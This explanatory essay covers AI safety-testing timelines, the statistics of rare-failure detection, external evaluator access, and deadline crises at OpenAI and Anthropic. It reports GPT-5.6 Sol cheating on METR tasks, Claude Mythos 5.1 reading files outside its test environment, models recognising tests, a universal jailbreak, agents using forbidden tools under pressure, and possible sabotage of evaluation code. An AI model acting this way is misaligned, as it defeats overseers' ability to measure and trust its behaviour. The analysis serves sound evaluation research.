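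The staff who specialised in testing for such dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They gathered in a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy also at the conference, and ran tests while Amodei joined by video. They then offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep to the schedule. Amodei recalled replying, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." He told them to take the time to test the model more rigorously.

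The work took almost a week, and the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly later than planned, on 24 February according to Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quotes the system card, in which the company wrote that it had settled on level 2 after its most rigorous evaluation process to date. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition, but the investment round went through and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became a serious rival to other companies' models. Anthropic expected to reach level 3 soon, and in May it launched Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards.

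Two things in this story would be easy to copy. The person who could move the date heard about the problem from the people who had found it, not through a launch manager. He also refused an offer that many managers would have taken as a sign of dedication. Tired people working against a 72-hour limit could easily have missed something.

### Comparing the decisions

OpenAI arranged GPT-4o's safety tests around its launch date, whereas Anthropic moved a launch date to keep a test. This comparison makes Anthropic look a little better than it should, because the two companies had different evidence. Senior staff had given Anthropic's leaders a specific warning about one of the worst things a model could do. OpenAI's leaders had a general worry about time, and even critics inside the company expected the model to pass. Nobody knows what OpenAI's leaders would have done with a warning like Anthropic's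 in 2024, although the company did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after bad test results.

The two periods also covered different amounts of testing. OpenAI ran its whole set of catastrophic-risk tests on the new version of GPT-4o in a week, while Anthropic spent almost a week on one question about one danger, on top of the tests it had already done.

In both cases, people had decided beforehand what would happen if the results were bad. OpenAI would have launched the older version, and Anthropic would have had to add safeguards or wait. Staff under pressure are more likely to report bad news if they know what will happen next, and a manager has less room to argue that the news doesn't matter. Google's late card could not have affected the launch in this way, because the model was already in use.

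### Haste and harm

The evidence for haste is strong for GPT-4o, because an OpenAI representative confirmed that testing took one week and that the schedule was squeezed. It is fairly good for o3, since eight people described shorter schedules and OpenAI accepted that test periods had shrunk but disputed that this was a problem. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, there is solid evidence of late reporting but none of rushed testing.

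The evidence for harm is much weaker, since nobody has shown that any of these models did damage that a longer safety test would have prevented. The closest claim is in a lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in August 2025 by the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to his death and that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. But the week that employees complained about was for tests of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so another month of those tests might not have revealed how the model treated a distressed teenager over many conversations.

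A launch that caused no proven harm may still have been tested too briefly. Outsiders often cannot trace an attack or a fraud to a particular model, and most hurried launches may turn out well because most models have no disastrous flaw. Delaying Claude probably prevented no harm, since the extra tests found nothing that changed the decision. The delay was still sensible, because Amodei had to decide before he knew what the tests would find, when the possible loss was very large and waiting cost a few days of sales.

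### Anonymous testers and company spokespeople

Much of what the public knows about these launches comes from anonymous sources. They can be good witnesses to events, such as how many days they had with a model, which version they received and when they were invited to the launch party. Eight people who describe the same change are more convincing than one, unless they all heard it from the same colleague.

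Unnamed testers quoted in the press are less reliable on whether the time was enough than on the dates themselves. Testers who care about their work nearly always want longer, and those who are content with the schedule have little reason to contact a newspaper. Readers also cannot check what an unnamed person was able to see. A tester's claim that the company cared only about speed is an inference about other people's motives, so it deserves less weight than the same tester's account of the dates.

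Companies know far more than any single tester, but they choose what to reveal. Their statements are most informative when they admit something awkward, as OpenAI's representative did about GPT-4o. The claim "didn't cut corners" is not very informative without a description of the full set of tests. OpenAI's claim that the o3 checkpoints were basically identical to the final model is more useful because the company could support it by publishing results from the same tests on both versions.

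The account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet warrants the same suspicion, because the crucial exchange comes from Amodei, who looks good in it and whose company has advertised itself on billboards as "AI that you can trust". The launch date and the funding round are easy to confirm, but the staff's offer and his answer are harder to check. The length of the delay is also harder to check, because Anthropic had not announced an earlier launch date.

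The public record is also skewed, because reporters hear about rushed tests when they upset someone, and companies talk about delays that make them look responsible. A company that finished its tests on time, or skipped one without anyone noticing, appears in neither set of stories. Four well-known cases therefore cannot show how common rushed testing is or whether one company is generally more careful than another.

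Named outside testers help fill the gap. METR has a reputation to protect, and its statement about o3 cited the simple scaffolds as the reason for doubt. But outside testers depend on OpenAI for access and for approval to publish, so their published criticism may be milder than their actual views.

### Test periods from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

The six months for GPT-4 remain far longer than any outside test period reported since. METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, and had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release that August. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that two organisations had less than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had delayed a launch in February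 2025 for its own staff's tests, but it gave outsiders very little time later that year.

| Model and launch | Who tested | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers in general | Six months | Goldbach |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | From one week before release | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
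| o3, April 2025 | Some other testers | Less than a week | Goldbach |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside testers | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From four weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days | SecureBio |

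The figures do not form a clear trend. They cover different kinds of test, and some count days of work while others count days from first access to release. SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra are close to METR's 15 with o3, although GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable. SecureBio's 18 days are also fewer than the 20 business days, one of several proposed minimums, that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

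Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can try well-known prompts and run existing tests, but they usually lack time to design new ones, build special software for the model or repeat a test that failed. The results may then be hard to interpret. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that this might be because the model recognised it was being tested.

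Longer access also has a drawback, because over four weeks the company may change the model so much that testers evaluate something different from what it releases. This was the complaint about o3's checkpoints, and a longer test period could make the problem worse unless testers also get the final version. Charnock and colleagues also point out that time is only part of what testers need. A tester who can see the model's written reasoning, switch off its filters or read the company's own results can learn more in a week than one who can only type questions and read the answers.

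Some tests of a model's safeguards take much less time than others. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The method got past OpenAI's protections against cyberattack requests in general. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and that its own programme of outside testing had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks testers had verified. But the institute could not properly test that version, Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Hashim argued that the public had to take OpenAI's word for the repair, though he did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. By contrast, SecureBio was able to check OpenAI's repair to GPT-6.2 Astra before that model launched.

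In the largest change of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to run some alignment tests before their own staff can use a model widely, so a company may have weeks of evidence before outside testers start. Outside testers can still find things the company has not. While testing Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner of Anthropic saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

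## Working out how much testing time a release needs

Whether a launch date leaves enough time for safety testing depends on what kind of testing remains. A company can finish some of it sooner by paying for more computers or staff, but the rest takes about as long no matter how much it spends.

### What more computers and staff can speed up

Automated tests are the easiest to speed up. Testers write a set of tasks, software gives each task to the model many times, and a program or another model marks the attempts, or runs. Most runs don't depend on each other, so ten times as many computers can finish nearly ten times as many runs in a day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a search for bad behaviour in which the company launched twenty AI investigators at once, pooled their findings, had a model suggest twenty new lines of inquiry, and repeated the cycle about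 fifty times. The investigators in each cycle worked in parallel, but a new cycle couldn't start until the previous one had finished.

Studies with human experts are slower. For GPT-5, OpenAI had specialists work through their own biological scenarios with a version of the model that refused nothing, then score how much its guidance would help a novice and an expert like themselves. A company can have more specialists work in parallel, but it has to find people with the right knowledge, and adding people doesn't shorten a scenario that takes one specialist two days.

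New tests are also hard to produce quickly, and companies often need them because models become too capable for the old ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one of Anthropic's sets of hacking tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use that set to tell whether a later model was more dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Replacing a test involves deciding what to measure, building the tasks, and trying them on models whose abilities are already known.

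An odd result can take even longer to deal with, because testers cannot plan the investigation until they see it. METR (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model can complete half the time. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. More runs of the same tasks might have narrowed the margin of error, but they would not have settled how to count the cheating.

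If the result is a real problem, engineers have to fix the model and testers have to check the fix. After SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra, the updated versions took a week to arrive and the checks took another week. More computers can shorten the second round of tests, but testers can't start it until the fix is ready.

### The chance of finding a rare failure

For automated tests, a company can calculate how long it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something harmful in one run out of 2,000, such as deleting files it should have left alone, and that a team can examine 500 runs a day. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of runs:

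chance of seeing the failure at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One day of tests has a 22% chance of revealing this failure. That is close to the 20% in the earlier example, which weighed a day of tests against a day of delay, so a team could use this formula to estimate that chance.

If the team sees no failures in n runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the "rule of three". If the rate were higher, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

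| Days of testing | Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-2,000 failure | Highest likely failure rate if every run is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 22% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 71% | 0.12% |
| 12 | 6,000 | 95% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.03% |

The team therefore learns very little from a first day without failures. The model could be failing once in every 170 runs, twelve times as often as in the example, and the team might still have seen none.

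Even twenty clean days may not be enough for a popular product. If customers give the model a million such tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 300 failures a day. It is better to start with the failure rate the company could tolerate and divide three by that rate to get the number of clean runs required. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 runs, or 60 days at 500 runs a day. A company with ten times the computers could finish in six days if it could also examine the results ten times as fast.

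Counting clean runs will not work for the worst harms. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, the team would need three million clean runs, which would take 6,000 days. It would instead have to look for ways to provoke the failure, or rely on safeguards that limit the damage when it happens.

### When the calculation is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that they represent real use, and that the team recognises every failure it sees. Real tests often fall short on all three, which makes the true chance of finding a failure lower than the formula gives.

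Runs are not independent if many of them repeat nearly the same situation. Anthropic based its main automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6 on about 100,000 queries, but these grew out of only around 750 starting instructions. The company acknowledged that an audit of this size was certain to miss some very rare failures. Suppose a model always fails in one situation out of 2,000 and never in the others. A team that tests 750 situations has only a 31% chance of including a bad one, whether it tries each once or a hundred times. The team could improve its chances by writing more varied tasks, but not by using more computers to repeat the same ones.

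Test runs don't represent real use if customers use the model in ways the tests leave out. In a small pilot, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating ordinary computer programs. The model used a spreadsheet to give detailed instructions for making mustard gas, and the pilot found kinds of misuse that had been rare or absent in text-only tests. More text testing, even another 100,000 conversations, might not have revealed this misuse.

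Tests are also unrepresentative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed Claude Opus 4.6 single conversations and asked whether each was a test. The model recognised 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. But if the model in the example recognises 45% of its tests and never fails in those, only 55% of the runs can reveal the failure, and the chance of seeing it within five days falls from 71% to 50%. If it recognised every test, it would pass however long the company kept testing. For this reason, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers who study dangers such as deception need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

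### How long outside testers need

External testers need more time than the runs themselves take, because they also have to learn how the model works and adapt their tests to it. Charnock and colleagues start from the European code's 20 business days, which also leaves testers time to repeat runs often enough to trust the statistics.

Charnock and colleagues would base the length of testing and the depth of access on the type of release. For a minor update, they consider 20 business days enough, with testers able to question the model and read its reasoning. After a large jump in ability, testers should also be able to train the model further and see the probabilities behind its answers. If the release decision depends on the tests, or if the model's abilities have changed dramatically, they suggest full access to the model's internals and more than 20 days. They found no company that appeared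 to have given outside testers more than 20 days. The 20-day figure is a sensible convention, but their paper did not measure whether it is the minimum needed, since it classifies kinds of access and does not compare the results of shorter and longer tests.

A company that cannot offer 20 days can make up for some of the lost time by letting testers see the probabilities the model uses to choose each word. Testers can sometimes use these to estimate how likely a bad answer is without waiting for the model to give it, so they need fewer runs. Extra documents help less when time is short, because testers may not get through them.

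The objection that a model may change during a long test period applies less to its abilities than to its behaviour. When Anthropic assessed the dangerous abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, it took the highest score any snapshot had reached, cautiously assuming the final model might match it. Behaviour can improve or worsen with each round of training, so the company has to give testers the final version for a shorter second check. AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

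Other test periods have also fallen well short of 20 business days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, eight days for SecureBio with GPT-5.5 and one week for the US government's testers with Claude Opus 4.6. miclchen compiled the list with help from an AI model and checked only some of the entries. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI had no time with Claude Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had let it test Mythos 5.

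Testers have been fairly open about what they did not have time to do. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and found no case of the model sabotaging AI safety research. It warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident it would go undetected. AISI has also said that independent testing in general provides a snapshot, and that the science is too young to certify a system as safe.

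Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. It saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without new experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a statement that this work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anyone deciding on a release should treat a result like this as a missing test, because "Apollo found nothing extreme" can easily be mistaken for a pass in a hurried meeting.

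GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which reassured METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR pointed out that if a later model seemed better behaved, it might have improved, or it might have learned to hide its behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. No amount of testing before release could show which, and METR would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

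Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related criticism of testing only the final version. Some of the worst dangers may arise while staff are using a model internally, long before its release. The attack involving Hugging Face began much earlier in development than a test of the final version would have covered. In November, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and follow models through training, testing and internal use. If this works, outsiders will have much of their evidence before anyone sets a launch date. The pilot has only just begun, so it has not yet shown whether OpenAI will also listen to them when a launch date is close.

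### Letting AI models do the testing

AI models can save testers a lot of time, especially by reading the records of runs. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with catching many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

An imperfect AI reviewer can still be useful. Suppose one lets the team in the example examine 5,000 runs a day instead of 500, but overlooks one failure in five. One day of testing then has an 86% chance of catching the failure, up from 22%. This works only if the reviewer's mistakes are random. If it always overlooks the same kind of failure, more runs will not help. Anthropic once tested its auditing methods on models that included some it knew to be dangerous. The automated scores could not always distinguish these from models that were merely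 erratic, and people had to read the records as well.

Automated marking can also produce errors that nobody notices until after launch. A month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a better check for cheating on one of its web-search tests and found 11 improper solutions that the first check had missed. The correction lowered the score only from 86.8% to 86.6%, but anyone who used the score before launch had the wrong figure.

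Letting a model work on the tests themselves is riskier. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could use such work to hide what it can do. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk, because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous aims, and it had found no sign of such aims. But it warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

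Anthropic's reassurance is weaker than it looks, because some of the evidence that the model had no harmful aims may have come from software the model had helped to fix. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who gave Anthropic credit for publishing these details but called for independent testers with real authority. Ordinary mistakes are probably a more common danger than sabotage. If a model introduces an error that marks failures as passes, a tired engineer may welcome the good results and not check them.

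The company can catch such errors quickly by giving the test software some runs that contain known failures and checking whether it reports them. It can also use a different model to score the tests. Anthropic had a version of the older Claude Opus 4.5 conduct and score its main audit of Claude Opus 4.6, so the new model did not score itself, though two models from the same company may miss the same problems.

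AI agents may also take more forbidden shortcuts when told to hurry. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested twelve models on simulated jobs that they could finish with either a safe tool or a forbidden one. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agents received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. In other versions, the messages threatened, for example, financial losses or a shortage of computing power. Averaged over all six kinds of pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of cases, compared with 18.6% without pressure. The rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

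Pressure may not explain the whole increase, because each new message also gave the agent more chances to use the forbidden tool. The models are also old, and a safe tool that never works is an extreme situation. Still, testers lose nothing by leaving the launch date out of an agent's instructions, and they can stop the agent from changing the tests it runs.

### Counting back from the launch date

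Planning backwards from the launch date shows a company the last day on which a bad test result can still change the decision. This is more useful than planning forwards from the day the model is ready for testing, as companies often do.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Monday 1 March 2027. If a test gives a bad result, someone needs two working days to find out what went wrong, engineers need five to repair the model, testers need five to check the repaired model, and the safety advisers and the chief executive need two to read the results and decide. These steps take 14 working days, so a bad result has to arrive by the end of Monday 8 February, three weeks before the launch. The figures are invented, although the time for repair and retesting matches what OpenAI and SecureBio needed for GPT-6.2 Astra.

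After that date, the company can no longer repair and retest the model in time for the release. It could still limit the release to fewer users, which in this example takes three days to set up and check. It could also hold the release, or launch an older model that has already passed its tests, as OpenAI was prepared to do with GPT-4o.

| Bad result arrives by the end of | Working days needed | What the company can still do |
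|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 February | 2 to investigate, 5 to repair, 5 to retest, 2 to decide | Launch a repaired model on time |
| Wednesday 17 February | 2 to investigate, 3 to set up limits, 2 to decide | Launch on time to fewer users |
| Wednesday 24 February | 2 to decide | Hold the release or launch the older model |
| Friday 26 February | None available | Hold the release, if someone can stop it without the usual review |

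If the company finishes its main tests on 26 February, only the last row of the table still applies. The results may be accurate and the system card complete, but the company will not have time before the launch to fix any problems the tests reveal.

The five days of retesting allow 2,500 runs, at 500 a day. If the repair did nothing, the team would still have a 29% chance of seeing no failure and concluding that it had worked. Testers can reduce this chance by concentrating on the situations in which the failure first appeared. If it happens there once in 50 runs, 150 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The testers can spend the rest of the week checking that the repair has not caused a new problem elsewhere.

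On the same schedule, testers need the model by Tuesday 12 January, almost seven weeks before the launch, to fit in 20 working days of tests by 8 February. They would then have a 99% chance of finding the 1-in-2,000 failure in time to repair it. If the model arrives three weeks late, on 2 February, and the launch date stays the same, they have five days and a 71% chance. If it arrives on 8 February, they have one day and a 22% chance. To keep the 99% chance, the company has to postpone the launch by as many days as the model is late.

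## Answering a market opening or a government ultimatum

Counting back from a launch date works only if a company has weeks to spare. If an official gives it three days, or a stock exchange will open on Monday, there is no time to build a new test or repair a model. The decision may also be about who should run the company or what a customer may do with a model, and have little to do with test results. The other side may gain if the company hurries. Two cases are documented well enough to follow almost hour by hour. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its last limits on military use.

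### OpenAI's board, 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

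| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November, evening | The board tells Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she will be interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 November, noon | The directors dismiss Altman on a video call |
| Friday, about 12:30 p.m. | OpenAI announces the dismissal, half an hour before the US stock market closes |
| Saturday 18 November, 5 p.m. | A deadline that Altman's supporters had reportedly set for the board to resign passes |
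| Sunday 19 November, late evening | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch |
| Sunday, just before midnight | Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman |
| Monday 20 November, 6:30 a.m. | The stock market opens |
| Monday, during the day | More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to leave |
| Tuesday 21 November, about 10 p.m. | OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return |

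The directors had a successor and a short public statement ready, and they had taken legal advice. They also had evidence from Sutskever, who later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors and had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026 and put much of what happened that weekend on the record.

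The directors lacked an explanation that anyone outside the room could use. The statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour, not a single act. A pattern is a reasonable ground for dismissing somebody, but it takes longer to explain than a single act such as theft, and the directors had not worked out how to explain it to employees who liked their boss. On Saturday a senior manager told staff that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to anything about the company's safety practices.

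The board also had not consulted the people who could make its decision fail. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned the news when somebody pulled him out of a meeting, Parameter reports. He testified that the directors never gave him a reason, and he called the affair "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The board could not count on Murati, Altman's successor, either. She said Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), but she tried to bring him back within two days and signed the staff letter.

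Toner defended the secrecy in a 2024 podcast. She said the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. The speed with which Altman's supporters organised gives this argument some weight. It justifies silence before the vote but doesn't explain why the board had so little ready to say an hour afterwards. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

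The directors set the Friday deadline themselves, but as soon as they acted, they faced deadlines set by other people.

### Did the market or the staff decide it?

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the Monday opening put pressure on Microsoft and not directly on the board. Microsoft's shares fell nearly 2% on Friday afternoon. Nadella announced the plan to hire Altman and Brockman about six and a half hours before trading resumed, and the shares closed at a record high on Monday. The timing suggests he wanted investors to see a plan before they could sell, though keeping the researchers was reason enough to act that weekend.

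The threatened departures explain Altman's return better than the market opening does, since the talks went on for nearly two days after the market opened. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella testified he was very worried employees would leave "en masse", and Bloomberg Government describes Altman as returning after employees protested. By Monday even Sutskever had signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. If the board had insisted on its decision, it might have been left overseeing a company with almost no employees.

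Still, the market opening may have mattered indirectly. Microsoft had begun preparing to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its staff almost as soon as it heard of the firing, according to The American Bazaar. The staff letter relied on Microsoft's assurance of jobs for everyone. If Nadella announced the plan sooner because markets would open on Monday morning, the deadline helped make the staff's threat to leave credible. Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

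The directors won two concessions from Altman, who at first returned without a board seat and accepted an outside review. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and anyone who later considers removing the head of an AI company will remember that outcome.

### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous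 warfare. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft terms. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left Michael less room to compromise.

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry,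 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that frontier models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He also objected to surveillance, writing that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. He said the two threats were contradictory because one was based on Claude being a danger and the other on Claude being essential. If Anthropic lost the contract, he wrote, it would help the department move to another supplier without disrupting its operations.

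The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. DefenseScoop reported that it was still unclear on Friday how the department would carry out its threat.

Amodei had already refused the ultimatum when President Donald Trump acted at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies began to block Claude that day, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about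 what the sanctions meant for them.

The talks continued anyway. On the morning of Wednesday 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before, and Anthropic received it that Wednesday.

### The government's reasons and the courts' answers

The government's main argument, as acting attorney general Todd Blanche put it in April, was that operational control belonged to the president and the department and "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). An elected government is accountable to voters and courts for how it fights, while Anthropic answers to its owners. If every supplier could add its own limits to what the law already forbids, commanders would have to keep track of which restrictions applied to each supplier's software.

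Michael gave more specific reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it had sought an approval role in military decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. As evidence that it sought an approval role, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. A general could reasonably find that unacceptable. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use.

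Lin rejected most of this on 27 August. Undisputed evidence showed that once a Claude model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government then claimed instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin ruled that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

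She also found that the government had shown no urgency. The department tested each Claude model before using it and decided when to install a new one. It had worked under the two limits for two years and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after the deadline. Some of the hurry may have had a military reason, since by 5 March Amodei was referring to "major combat operations" in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). But the plan for a six-month handover is hard to reconcile with treating the supplier as too dangerous to keep past Friday evening.

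A different court took the government's side. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the second designation before the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation because it was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority did not accept that Hegseth had retaliated, and it thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might stop working and cause an operation to fail. This is a better argument than the one about remote control, because a model can refuse a task even if its maker has no access to it.

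Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, had made a similar case against Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then, more than eight months had passed since the government issued its three-day ultimatum, and American courts had not agreed on whether it could carry it out.

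### OpenAI's agreement the same night

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the sanctions, announced it late that evening and explained it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said it could enforce these limits better than earlier suppliers because its models would run only in the cloud, behind filters it controlled, with its own security-cleared staff involved. It had asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

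The contract nevertheless allowed "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. Its surveillance clause forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and otherwise relied on existing law. It did not mention data the government buys. Amodei had publicly described that gap the day before. OpenAI's lawyers could have found it in a few minutes by comparing the contract with his statement.

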